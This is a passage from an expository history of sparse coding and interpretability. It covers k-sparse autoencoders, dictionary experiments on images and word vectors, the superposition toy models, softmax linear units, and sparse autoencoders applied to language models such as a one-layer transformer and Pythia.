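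The rule resembles competitive learning with k winners, and it also produced dead units. When k was small from the start, a few units came to respond to groups of inputs early, and the others never learned. Makhzani and Frey therefore started with a large k and lowered it steadily over the first half of training, for example from 100 to 15.

Keeping the k largest totals does not always find the best sparse description. Makhzani and Frey proved that this method picks the right atoms if k times the largest overlap between any two atoms is at most half the ratio of the smallest active coefficient to the largest. If k is 25 and the active coefficients are all equal, no two atoms in the dictionary can overlap by more than 0.02. This worst-case condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can still work in typical cases where atoms overlap more. In *Sparse coding and autoencoders* (2017),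 Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues proved that one layer of thresholded units finds the active atoms with high probability if the atoms overlap little and the encoder's weights are already close to them.

The choice of k also determined what the units represented. With 1,000 units trained on handwritten digits, a k of 100 produced small local marks, 40 produced longer strokes, and 10 produced nearly whole digits. A classifier trained on the codes had an error rate of 1.54% with k at 40, 1.35% at 25 and 2.10% at 10, compared with 7.20% on raw pixels. The best setting for classification was thus between fragments and whole digits, but that did not make it the one correct level of detail for describing the data.

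### Does the dictionary matter?

Researchers had generally credited the success of sparse coding to the atoms it learned. Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, tested this by combining dictionaries from one method with encoders from another. Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten categories. Each dictionary had 1,600 atoms of 6 by 6 pixels, and a linear classifier learned the categories from the resulting codes. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly in cross-validation:

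| Source of the dictionary | Its usual encoder | Sparse coding | Single pass with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 70.5 | 74.0 | 73.2 |
| Randomly chosen image patches | 76.0 | 76.6 | 78.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.8 | 76.5 | 76.7 |
| Sparse coding | 77.9 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| Vector quantization (one atom per patch) | 71.4 | 78.7 | 78.9 |

In the first column, sparse coding beats vector quantization, a close relative of k-means, by 6.5 points. The difference disappears when both dictionaries use the same encoder. A dictionary of patches cut at random from the photographs came within about two points of the learned dictionaries. Coates and Ng concluded that a large dictionary only needs to cover the space of inputs roughly, so that some atoms are close to any given patch. They expected learning to matter more for small dictionaries.

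The encoder made more difference when labels were scarce. On Caltech 101, an object-recognition test with 30 labeled images per category, a dictionary learned by sparse coding gave 72.6% accuracy with the full optimization and 67.7% with the single pass. The full optimization still worked just as well when the dictionary's atoms were random samples.

Denil (2012), in *Recklessly Approximate Sparse Coding*, explained why the simple encoder did so well. Its single pass is the same as the first step of a standard sparse coding algorithm that starts with all coefficients at zero. Both compute each atom's match with the input, subtract λ and replace negative results with zero. Explaining away begins only at the algorithm's second step, which adds inhibition. In the earlier example with an overlap of 0.6, that step changes the code from 0.9 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.

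These results encouraged engineers to use large dictionaries and encoders that need little computation. They also mean that high classification accuracy is weak evidence that a dictionary has captured the real components of images. A classifier can compensate for imprecise or redundant atoms by combining many of them, but this does not help a person interpret a single atom.

### The cat-face unit

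Most learned features were still edges, but many researchers expected further layers to combine them into parts and then objects. A slide by Ng (2013) shows this progression for a network trained on faces, from pixels to edges to "object parts" to "object models". The training images were aligned pictures of faces, so people had already done part of the sorting.

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, removed that help. They trained a network with about a billion weights on single frames from 10 million YouTube videos, using 1,000 machines for three days. The network repeated three operations three times, much as the neocognitron had alternated its layers. Units first filtered a small area of the image, then pooling units combined neighboring filters. A normalization step then subtracted the average activity of nearby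 units from each unit's activity and divided the result by the overall strength of the nearby activity. Training minimized reconstruction error plus a penalty on the activity of the pooling units, which favored having few active groups of filters.

After training, Le and colleagues tested every unit as a face detector, choosing the best of 20 thresholds for each. The best unit classified 81.7% of 37,000 test images correctly. Answering "no face" every time would have scored 64.8%, and the best of 100,000 simple filters scored 74%. When they removed images with detectable faces from the training data and trained again, the score fell to 72.5%, so the selectivity depended on faces in the training data. With the original training data but no normalization step, the score was 78.5%.

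The best unit for cat faces scored 74.8%, against 67.2% for the best simple filter and 64.8% for guessing. Le and colleagues searched for the image that would excite this unit most and found one that looked like a cat's face. They presented the work as a test of whether "grandmother neurons" could arise from unlabeled data.

The experiment showed that units competing to give a sparse, accurate description can become somewhat selective for objects without labels. It gives much weaker support to the expectation that each unit in such a network stands for one concept. The researchers needed labeled test images to find the best unit among many, and that unit was only ten percentage points more accurate than always answering "no cat".

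### Why supervised learning took over

The same work gave an early sign that large networks could improve without unsupervised learning. On a version of ImageNet with 22,000 categories of labeled images, the best earlier accuracy was 9.3%. The large network reached 13.6% when trained from random weights on labels alone, and 15.8% when it started with the features learned from unlabeled images. About two thirds of the improvement therefore did not depend on unsupervised learning.

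In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet competition with AlexNet, a convolutional network trained entirely on labeled images. Its five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. *A Sparse Coding Interpretation of Neural Networks and Theoretical Implications* (Bowren, 2021) attributes the revival of neural networks to larger datasets and faster graphics processors, and describes how interest in multilayer sparse coding then declined. Sparse coding had been most useful when labels were scarce, and for many vision tasks they no longer were. Learning features by reconstruction also uses capacity on whatever is common in images, whether or not it helps to tell the categories apart, while backpropagation from the labels trains every layer for the task itself. *Backpropagation Rules for Sparse Coding*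 (Mairal) describes features learned by reconstruction as often suboptimal for supervised tasks.

One of the two elements that AlexNet kept from the older networks was the rectified unit, or ReLU, which outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Fukushima's cells had worked this way, and AlexNet used ReLUs mainly because they made training much faster. With a bias of −λ, a rectified unit performs the same calculation as the single-pass encoder. As Bowren notes, this equals full sparse coding only if the atoms are at right angles, and the sparse-coding interpretation fails for positive biases. AlexNet's training included no penalty on activity, so nothing required only a few units to be active, although many were silent for a given image.

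The other was local response normalization, which Krizhevsky and colleagues described as a form of lateral inhibition. It divides a unit's activation by

(2 + 0.0001 × s)^0.75,

where s is the sum of the squared activations of the unit itself and up to four neighbors at the same place in the image. A unit with an activation of 100 and silent neighbors outputs 44. If one neighbor has an activation of 200, the output falls to 23. The division resembles the cognitron's shunting inhibition, but without the subtraction it can never silence a unit. Which units counted as neighbors was also arbitrary, since it depended on the order in which the network listed its filters and not, as in sparse coding, on how much they overlapped.

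Krizhevsky and colleagues reported that the normalization lowered the error by one to two percentage points. In 2014 Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman tested it in a deeper network, found no benefit, and left it out of their other models to save memory and time. Many later image networks instead used batch normalization, which rescales each unit's total using that unit's values for other images and involves no competition between units.

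## Finding hidden features in trained networks, 2015–2022

Networks trained on labels had overtaken sparse coding by the mid-2010s, but it was hard to tell what features they had learned. Some researchers therefore began to apply dictionary learning to the vectors inside trained models. The mathematics was nearly the same as for image patches, but the dictionary was now meant to show what the model represents rather than to help a classifier.

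### The senses of a word

The search for hidden features began with word vectors. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe give each word a vector, a list of typically a few hundred numbers, based on which words tend to appear near it. Words used in similar ways get similar vectors, but people can rarely interpret a single number in the list.

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, borrowed the idea of an overcomplete code from Olshausen and Field. They used the standard sparse coding objective, with a small added penalty to keep the dictionary atoms short. They turned GloVe vectors of 300 numbers into codes of 3,000 numbers, 91% of which were zero. Each word still had about 270 nonzero entries, nearly as many as in its original vector.

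The average score over seven language tasks and four kinds of word vector rose from 71.0 to 75.2. Coates and Ng's experiments on images suggest that such gains are weak evidence that single atoms are meaningful. In a more direct test, judges saw five words: four that ranked highest on one dimension and an intruder that ranked low on it, such as "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity". They found the intruder 57% of the time for the original vectors and 71% for the sparse ones, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The test covered only the 25 dimensions with the highest variance for each kind of vector.

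*Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016) proved that, under a simple statistical model of text, the vector for a word with several meanings is approximately an average of the vectors its senses would have had as separate words, weighted by how often each sense occurs. If 70% of the uses of "tie" refer to clothing and 30% to a drawn match, the vector is about 0.7 times the clothing vector plus 0.3 times the match vector.

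They tested this by merging random pairs of unrelated words into invented words, then learning new vectors. With 1,000 merged pairs, the cosine similarity between the predicted and learned GloVe vectors averaged 0.91, where 1 means the same direction. The average fell to 0.77 when the merged pairs covered about 90% of the vocabulary.

The average alone does not reveal the senses, because infinitely many sets of vectors add up to the vector for "tie". Arora and colleagues narrowed the choice by using one dictionary for the whole vocabulary, so that an atom used for "tie" would also have to help represent "shoe" or "jacket". They used K-SVD to learn about 2,000 atoms from 300-dimensional vectors, with at most five atoms per word. The words closest to the five atoms for "tie" concerned clothing, sports seasons, match scores, electrical wiring and opera singers. The opera singer atom was a mistake,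 and they found that such mistakes were common for a word's fifth atom and sometimes occurred for the fourth. Allowing more atoms per word mostly added noise.

Repeating the procedure from different random starting points produced a large fraction of the same atoms in nearly the same form. This is better evidence of real structure than a list of appealing examples. Still, around 100 atoms seemed meaningless. In another test, the method picked an ambiguous word's true senses from 20 candidates. When it chose four, 65% of its choices were correct and it found 75% of the true senses. Non-native English speakers did about as well.

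In *SPINE* (2017), Subramanian and colleagues replaced the optimization for each word with a sparse autoencoder. They added random noise to the word vectors and trained the network to produce sparse codes with no negative entries. *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain* (2020) describes SPINE's loss as a reconstruction error plus two other terms, and traces the design to the autoencoders of Ng and of Makhzani and Frey. Researchers were using sparse autoencoders to interpret learned word vectors several years before they applied them to large language models.

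### Inside a language model

A word vector is the same wherever the word appears, but BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word at each layer. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) decomposed these vectors, which have 768 dimensions in the 12-layer version they used. Bruno Olshausen and Yann LeCun were among the researchers, so the paper deliberately continued the earlier work.

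Each layer adds to these vectors rather than replacing them, so a feature from an early layer can persist in later ones. Yun and colleagues therefore learned a single overcomplete dictionary for all layers. They used sparse coding with nonnegative coefficients and gave common words less weight so that "the" and "a" would not dominate. Training took about two days on one graphics card. They interpreted an atom by looking at the words and contexts that gave it the largest coefficients.

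One atom came to track "left" as a verb, as in "the mob eventually left". In the input to the first layer, its average coefficient was no higher for the verb than for other uses of the word. By layer 4, a classifier using only this coefficient could almost separate the verb from other uses. It scored 96.5 on a combined measure of precision and recall, compared with 96.3 for a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech.

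Other atoms responded to longer patterns. One responded to measurements followed by a conversion, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". None of its 200 strongest examples at layer 6 fitted this pattern, but 64.5% did at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10. Another responded to repeated passages of text, regardless of content.

Some of the labels oversimplified what the atoms responded to. Yun and colleagues described one atom as "light", meaning the light that makes things visible, but its strongest examples include a light-brown Volkswagen, a light-industrial building and a toy company called Early Light. They labeled another "consecutive adjectives" and tested it by editing a sentence that praised an album. The atom's coefficient was 9.5 for the original and 8.2 with negative adjectives, but only 6.2 with neutral ones such as "electronic". The atom therefore seems to respond partly to evaluation, which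 the label omits. The strongest examples also provide little evidence about the weaker activations, which may have other causes.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

Chris Olah and colleagues found that many units in image-recognition networks do not represent a single feature, which is a reason to use dictionary learning. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), they generated images that strongly activate a chosen unit, much as Le and colleagues had done for the cat-face unit. One unit responded to both animal faces and car bodies. In *Zoom In* (2020), they called units that respond to several unrelated things "polysemantic" and described one that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

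They also followed a car feature from one layer to the next. One unit detected cars quite cleanly, but the next layer spread the feature over several units that mostly detected dogs. Since dogs and cars rarely appear in the same place, sharing units would cause little confusion. This suggested that networks mix features because they have more features than units, an explanation that became known as the superposition hypothesis.

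Polysemantic units are common in language models too. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, a 2024 research post, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 units in GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 units, or 1.7%.

### Toy Models of Superposition

In a real network, nobody knows the true features, so it is hard to test whether there are more of them than dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built networks small enough to avoid this problem. The input x is a list of n numbers, each of which is a feature by definition. A feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a vector h with only m dimensions, then tries to recover it:

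h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of h with that feature's direction, adds a bias, and replaces negative results with zero. Training minimizes

Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

averaged over inputs, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. This is a sparse autoencoder turned inside out, with a sparse input and a narrow, dense middle layer.

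With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network represented depended on how often they were zero. When every feature was always active, the network gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and ignored the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. An otherwise identical network that skipped the final step of replacing negative values with zero never represented more features than it had dimensions.

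The smallest case shows why that step matters. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, consider two on-off features that share one dimension, with directions 1 and −1. If only the first is on, h is 1, so the first reads 1 and the second reads −1, which becomes 0. The readings are wrong only if both features are on, because they then cancel and both read 0. If each feature is independently on with probability p, the total expected error is 2p². Giving the whole dimension to one feature and always reading the other as 0 has an expected error of p. For p = 0.1, the error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 without. A purely linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

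### Why the change is sudden

The same example can show what Elhage and colleagues call a phase change. Suppose an error on the second feature is weighted I times as heavily as an error on the first. The loss is Ip if the second feature is ignored, p if the first is ignored, and (1 + I)p² if they share the dimension. When p is 0.1, the loss is lowest if the second feature is ignored for I below 1/9, shares the dimension for I between 1/9 and 9, and gets the whole dimension for I above 9. At the first boundary, the best weight for the second feature jumps from 0 to −1. When p is 0.5, the loss from sharing is never lower than both alternatives.

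Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension across a grid of sparsity and importance values. They found the same three outcomes, with mostly sharp boundaries between them. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the main results. Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved a version without biases and found that some of the transitions were gradual. The Redwood researchers found that the boundaries looked quite different with other nonlinear functions, so the toy model's exact conditions for superposition do not carry over directly to other networks.

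### The pentagon

Place five directions of length 1 in a plane, 72 degrees apart, and number them in order around the circle. Neighbours have a dot product of 0.31, and directions two steps apart have a dot product of −0.81. Before any bias, the readings are:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only feature 1 is active | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
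| Features 1 and 3 are active | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

In the first row, the negative readings become zero, and a bias of −0.31 removes the two false positives. The bias also lowers the true reading to 0.69, but the network can offset this with slightly longer directions. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, a feature at full strength has a reading of exactly 1, and the other four have readings of 0.

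In the second row, feature 2 is absent but has the highest reading. A bias of −0.31 removes the readings for the two features that are present and leaves only the one for feature 2. This false reading is a "ghost" of the kind Földiák described in sparse codes.

A better readout would not solve this problem. The directions for features 1 and 3 add up to 0.62 times the direction for feature 2, so h is the same as if only feature 2 were active, at a strength of 0.62. A sparse coding algorithm would also return feature 2, because that takes one atom instead of two.

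Superposition therefore works only if such combinations are rare. If each of the five features is independently active 10% of the time, two or more are active in 8% of inputs, compared with 81% if each is active half the time. Pairs of neighbouring features are less harmful than other pairs. When two neighbours are active, both read 1.31 and the other three are negative, so the network still identifies the right features.

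### Other arrangements

To study larger networks, Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They measured how much of a dimension each feature had to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is the direction Wᵢ scaled to length 1. The sum includes the feature itself. For the pentagon, this gives 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) = 2/5, which is two dimensions divided equally among five features.

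As sparsity varied, the values clustered at a few fractions. Besides 2/5, these included 3/4 for features arranged as a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for an opposite pair and 3/8 for a square antiprism, a shape with eight corners. Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electrons that repel each other would spread out on a sphere. A large network could combine many such groups at right angles to one another, so that features in different groups did not interfere.

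The regular shapes depend on the features being equally important, equally common and independent. When one feature in a pentagon was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network dropped it and arranged the other four as two opposite pairs. Features that tended to occur together got perpendicular directions if there was room and neighbouring directions otherwise. With even less room, the network merged them and represented only their sum. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions. A network may therefore lack separate directions for two concepts that usually occur together, even if a person would distinguish them.

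None of this yet explains polysemantic units, because the vector h has no preferred axes. Rotating all the directions together would leave the output unchanged. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks with 40 nonlinear units in the middle layer to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were always active, each unit responded to one feature. As the features became rarer, more units responded to several, until all of them did. At intermediate levels of rarity, some units responded most strongly to one feature and more weakly to others, as units in real language models often do.

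These experiments show that training can produce superposition when the input consists of many sparse features. Elhage and colleagues built those features into the data, so the results do not establish that the inputs to real networks have this form. The researchers based the assumption of sparsity on studies of natural images, including Olshausen and Field's. They also warned that the geometric shapes might be peculiar to the toy model.

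### When a known dictionary is enough

Compressed sensing, a field of mathematics that developed in the 2000s, studies when a long but sparse list of numbers can be recovered from a much shorter list of measurements. This is relevant to whether features can be recovered from a layer that holds more of them than it has dimensions. In the toy model, the long list is x, the measurements are h, and the dictionary W is known.

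Sparse lists can be recovered from their measurements only if no two of them give the same measurements. For lists with at most k active features, this means that no atom in any group of 2k can be a weighted sum of the others. In the pentagon, any two directions meet this condition but no three do, because at least one of any three directions in a plane is a weighted sum of the other two. Recovery is therefore guaranteed for one active feature but not for two.

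For practical recovery, a stronger condition suffices. Every small group of atoms must behave almost as if its members were at right angles. Random dictionaries usually satisfy this if the number of dimensions is at least a constant times

k log(d/k),

where d is the number of features. With 10,000 features and ten active at once, this is about 69 times the constant. An optimization that looks for the sparsest description, or minimizes the sum of the coefficients' sizes, can then recover the list exactly.

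The number of dimensions needed depends heavily on how the features are read. Shi and colleagues report that for a single linear map, this number grows almost as fast as the square of k, even if the map only has to be approximately right. A linear map followed by a simple nonlinear function, the encoder in most sparse autoencoders, can do better on some data, as the two-feature example shows, but it has no comparable general guarantee.

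Elhage and colleagues used the same theory to estimate how many features could fit in a layer. If each feature is active for a fixed share of inputs, adding features also increases the number active at once, so the limit is proportional to the number of dimensions. Up to a constant factor, the limit is about 22 features per dimension if each is active 1% of the time, and about 145 at 0.1%.

In a trained network the dictionary is unknown, and accurate reconstruction does not prove that a learned dictionary contains the network's own directions. Elhage and colleagues nevertheless described finding the directions as a fairly standard, though enormous, sparse coding problem. For a large model, the data might cover millions of units and billions of tokens, and the dictionary might need to be at least a thousand times larger than the layer. The alternative was to train models with less superposition,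 for example by penalizing activity or using a different activation function, such as Anthropic's softmax linear units. Elhage and colleagues expected such models to perform worse if the number of units stayed the same.

### Composition and superposition

Researchers often asked how superposition related to the distributed representations of the 1980s. Olah (2023) answered in *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition*, using Thorpe's codes for four colours and four shapes. The eight-unit code, which has separate units for colours and shapes, relies on composition, while the four-unit code relies on superposition and uses arbitrary patterns. Thorpe had placed both codes on a scale from local to distributed, but Olah argued that composition and superposition are different, competing strategies.

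Four on-off units can form only 16 patterns. They can represent 16 unrelated items one at a time, or four features in any combination, but not 16 features in any combination, which would take 65,536 patterns. Hinton and colleagues had presented generalization and room for extra concepts as joint advantages of distributed representations. Olah attributes generalization to composition and the extra room to superposition, so in his account a network gains one partly at the expense of the other.

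Sparsity allows a compromise because, when most combinations of features never occur, the network can use their patterns for other features. Thorpe had described such a code, with some pairs of units representing colours and others shapes. Units A and B together might represent green, and D and E might represent square. Directions in activation space then have clear meanings even though single units do not, as dictionary learning assumes.

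Olah's examples also show a limit of using a simple classifier to test for a feature. In the fully local code, a classifier can detect red by adding up the four units for red shapes, even though the code has no separate feature for red.

### Mixed units without superposition

Superposition is only one possible cause of polysemantic units. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* argued that many researchers conflated superposition with polysemanticity, and described three other ways such units could arise.

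The features might fit within the available dimensions but not line up with the units, as in the earlier network whose units represented a + b and a − b. Such a mixture can be useful. For example, a network can compute xy as ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, so its units may respond to both x and y even though there are only two features. A network might also represent some information nonlinearly, so that no fixed direction corresponds to it, or memorize its data in something like an arbitrary binary code, with no meaningful features.

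A network can also mix features by chance. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on small networks with enough units for every feature to have its own. The random starting weights sometimes favoured the same unit for two features, and pressure toward sparse activity then kept both features on that unit.

The choice of method depends on the cause of the mixing. If a layer has no more features than dimensions, and the features are merely rotated away from the units, a dictionary no larger than the layer can separate them. An overcomplete dictionary is needed only if the layer has more features than dimensions. The post demonstrated none of the alternatives in a real model, and it described superposition as the probable cause of much of the mixing that researchers had observed.

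## Sparse autoencoders on language models, 2022–2024

In 2022, researchers who suspected that superposition was hiding a model's features could either change how they trained models, so that each unit would represent one feature, or decompose the activations of a model that was already trained. Anthropic tried the first approach before settling on the second, and much of the field followed.

### Softmax linear units

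Language models contain feedforward layers, in which each unit usually computes its output from its own total alone. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, made the units of such a layer compete. They multiplied each total by its softmax, which is the exponential of that total divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the totals. A large total anywhere in the layer therefore lowers the output of every other active unit. With four units, the results are:

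| Totals | Outputs |
|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.79, 0, 0, 0 |
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

The first and last vectors of totals are equally long, but the first keeps 95% of its length and the last only 25%. This was meant to encourage the model to put each feature on its own unit. Unlike in sparse coding, where two units inhibit each other only if their atoms overlap, the inhibition here did not depend on what the units represented.

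The change made units easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Adding a normalization step after the competition let models with up to 64 layers match ordinary models of nearly the same size.

To measure interpretability, evaluators spent a minute or two reading the texts that most strongly activated each unit, without knowing which model it came from, and looked for a single rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with competition and extra normalization, they found such a rule for about 60% of the units at sizes up to 40 layers, compared with 35% in ordinary models. At 64 layers the figures were 42% and 33%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with only 60 units from each model. A 16-layer model with the extra normalization but no competition scored about halfway between the two types, so competition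 probably accounts for only part of the gain.

Normalization also undid some of the effect of competition. It subtracts the layer's average output and divides by the standard deviation. Totals of 1, 1, 0 and 0 give outputs of 0.37, 0.37, 0 and 0, while totals of 4, 4, 0 and 0 give 1.96, 1.96, 0 and 0. Normalization turns both sets of outputs into 1, 1, −1 and −1, so a pattern that competition had weakened reaches the next layer at full strength.

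Elhage and colleagues suspected that the models used this to carry features that did not line up with any unit. They did an informal, unblinded check of one unit that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After normalization, its weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to either word. They later lost confidence in their main test, because a unit's strongest examples reveal little about its weaker activations. In 2023, Anthropic examined the whole range of activations, using sparse autoencoders instead of softmax linear units.

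### Why sparse units can still be mixed

Anthropic also trained models in which only one unit in a layer was active at a time, which rules out superposition. Many units still responded to several unrelated features. *Towards Monosemanticity* explains why with a small example.

Suppose features A, B, C and D are equally common and never occur together, and each determines a different next token. The model has one unit, which is on or off. The loss, as in ordinary language-model training, is the average negative log probability the model gives to the correct token. If the unit is on only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty when the unit is on and gives the other three tokens a probability of 1/3 each when it is off. The loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the unit is on for both A and B, the model can always narrow the choice to two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore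 favours the mixed unit, even if A and B have nothing in common.

The mixed unit is better because it is on half the time and therefore conveys the most information, by the calculation Hinton and colleagues used in 1986.

The argument assumes, among other things, that units are scarce. With three units, the model could use one each for A, B and C, represent D by activating none of them, and reach a loss of zero. The argument also assumes that no feature is very common. If A made up half of the data and the other three a sixth each, a unit for A alone would give a loss of 0.55, versus 0.61 for a unit that also responded to B. Most features of text are much rarer than that, so this exception may matter little in practice.

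The problem also depends on the loss function. If the model instead minimized the squared error of its four predicted probabilities, both units would give the same loss of 0.5. Sparse autoencoders minimize squared error, so Anthropic expected them to avoid the problem even though language models could not. Anthropic concluded that changing the architecture would not produce fully monosemantic language models, in which every unit responds to a single feature. That conclusion is based on a toy example and experiments with a few designs, and other researchers have since returned to training models with sparse units.

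### A test with known features

An autoencoder might rebuild activations accurately from the wrong directions. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a 2022 interim report from Conjecture by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, tested for this problem on artificial data. They chose twice as many random directions as dimensions and generated each data point as a weighted sum of a few of them. To make the data more realistic, they made some directions more common than others and some likely to occur together. They then trained a simple autoencoder with one layer of rectified units and a penalty on the sizes of its activations.

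For each true direction, they found the learned atom with the highest cosine similarity, then averaged these similarities. Suppose the true directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the learned atoms are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The best matches have similarities of 1 and 0.8, so the score is 0.9. To their slight surprise, the autoencoder recovered the true directions almost completely across a nearly tenfold range of penalties and with dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* replicated the result and released code for it.

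Conjecture's researchers also looked for ways to recognize a good dictionary without knowing the true directions. In the artificial data, dead units appeared when the dictionary was too large or the penalty too high, and dictionaries of different sizes agreed best when the smaller one was the right size. Neither pattern appeared clearly in a small six-layer language model. Even the largest dictionaries had no dead units, and dictionaries of different sizes often learned different atoms.

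The researchers took this as very weak evidence that a model with vectors of 256 numbers might represent more than 100,000 features. Sharkey later regretted publishing that figure and suspected that the autoencoders had not trained long enough. Two 2023 studies using the same basic method replaced this half of the report.

### Towards Monosemanticity

The larger of the two studied a language model with a single layer, which included 512 feedforward units. Anthropic recorded the activations of those units as a vector x and trained an autoencoder to rebuild it:

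z = max(0, E(x − c) + b)

x′ = Dz + c

The encoder E turns x into a longer list of numbers, z, whose entries are the latents. The columns of D are the dictionary's atoms, each of length 1. The vector b contains the encoder's biases, and c is a learned offset that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. Training minimizes

‖x − x′‖² + λΣzᵢ,

averaged over the data, with the squared error also averaged over the 512 elements of x. Latents can't be negative, so their sum is the same as the sum of their sizes. This is the sparse coding objective, but with a one-pass encoder in place of the inference step.

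The main run had 4,096 latents, or eight per unit, and other runs had between 512 and 131,072. Each run used about 8 billion activation vectors, because more data seemed to make the latents sharper and easier to interpret.

Anthropic had first tried several of the classic iterative methods, but preferred the autoencoder for two reasons. It could handle very large datasets, which the researchers thought necessary for finding rare features. They also worried that an iterative method might be too strong, recovering features that are present in the activations but that the model cannot use. Finding the sparsest description of a vector exactly can take an impractical amount of computation, and the model does not do this. The autoencoder's encoder, a linear map followed by rectified units, is much like one of the model's own layers, so it should separate features about as well as the model does.

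The first reason is practical and holds regardless of what the model computes. The second is less certain for deeper models, because their later layers can continue separating features that one layer could not. A one-pass encoder may therefore separate features less well than the model does.

The encoder could still reduce interference, because its weights for a latent did not have to match that latent's atom. Anthropic found that the encoder weights of similar latents pointed further apart than their atoms did. Neel Nanda, who replicated the main results on another one-layer model, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder weights and its atom.

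### What the latents responded to

One latent responded to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training data but accounted for 81% of the tokens that activated the latent. That share rose from 25% among its weakest activations to 98% among the strong ones. Raising the latent to its maximum made the model write Arabic script after a list of numbers. No single unit responded to Arabic script in the same way, and the unit with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

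The researchers had chosen this latent because it was easy to check. To assess typical latents, one of them scored a random sample of latents and units without knowing which were which. The scores covered 412 ranges of activation, from weak to strong. The median score out of 14 was 12 for latents and 0 for units, which means that the evaluator could not form a hypothesis about a typical unit. The sample excluded 168 dead latents and 292 that were almost never active.

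A larger evaluation then used Anthropic's language model Claude to write an explanation of each latent and unit from examples. In a separate session, Claude used only the explanation to predict activations on new text, and its predictions were better for latents than for units. Claude also used the explanations to judge which tokens a latent or unit would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for units, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

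A control experiment exposed a weakness in the first of these automated tests. Anthropic shuffled the model's weights and trained an autoencoder on the resulting activations. The median score for predicting activations was higher than for the real model, because many latents responded to just one token and were easy to explain. Human scores favoured the real model, and predictions about next tokens fell to chance for the shuffled one. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found broadly similar quality scores for random and trained models across model sizes and layers. A high automated score is therefore weak evidence that a latent reflects something the model learned. A latent's effects on the output, as with Arabic script, are stronger evidence because the autoencoder was not trained on them.

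Anthropic also measured how much of the layer's benefit to the model the latents captured. Replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction raised the model's loss by 21% as much as removing the layer's output did, so the latents recovered 79% of the benefit. The largest dictionary recovered 94.5%. Anthropic considered such percentages too generous, since a model with its feedforward layer removed is an especially poor baseline.

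### The same method on deeper models

The other 2023 study grew out of Conjecture's report, and Sharkey supervised it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly on the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a model adds its results. They used two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and trained each autoencoder in under an hour on one graphics card. The encoder and decoder shared weights, so they used the same direction to detect a feature and to rebuild it.

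GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each latent, and GPT-3.5 used it to predict the latent's activations. Each latent's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activations. In the early layers, latents scored well above single units, random directions and principal components on average, but this advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4 the latents scored about the same as components from independent component analysis, and in the last layer they were barely better than the alternatives. Individual scores varied widely, and the first five latents in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

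Dictionaries with fewer atoms than the activation vectors had dimensions were about as interpretable as larger ones, though they reconstructed the activations less accurately. A dictionary's interpretability is therefore not evidence that the layer contains more features than dimensions.

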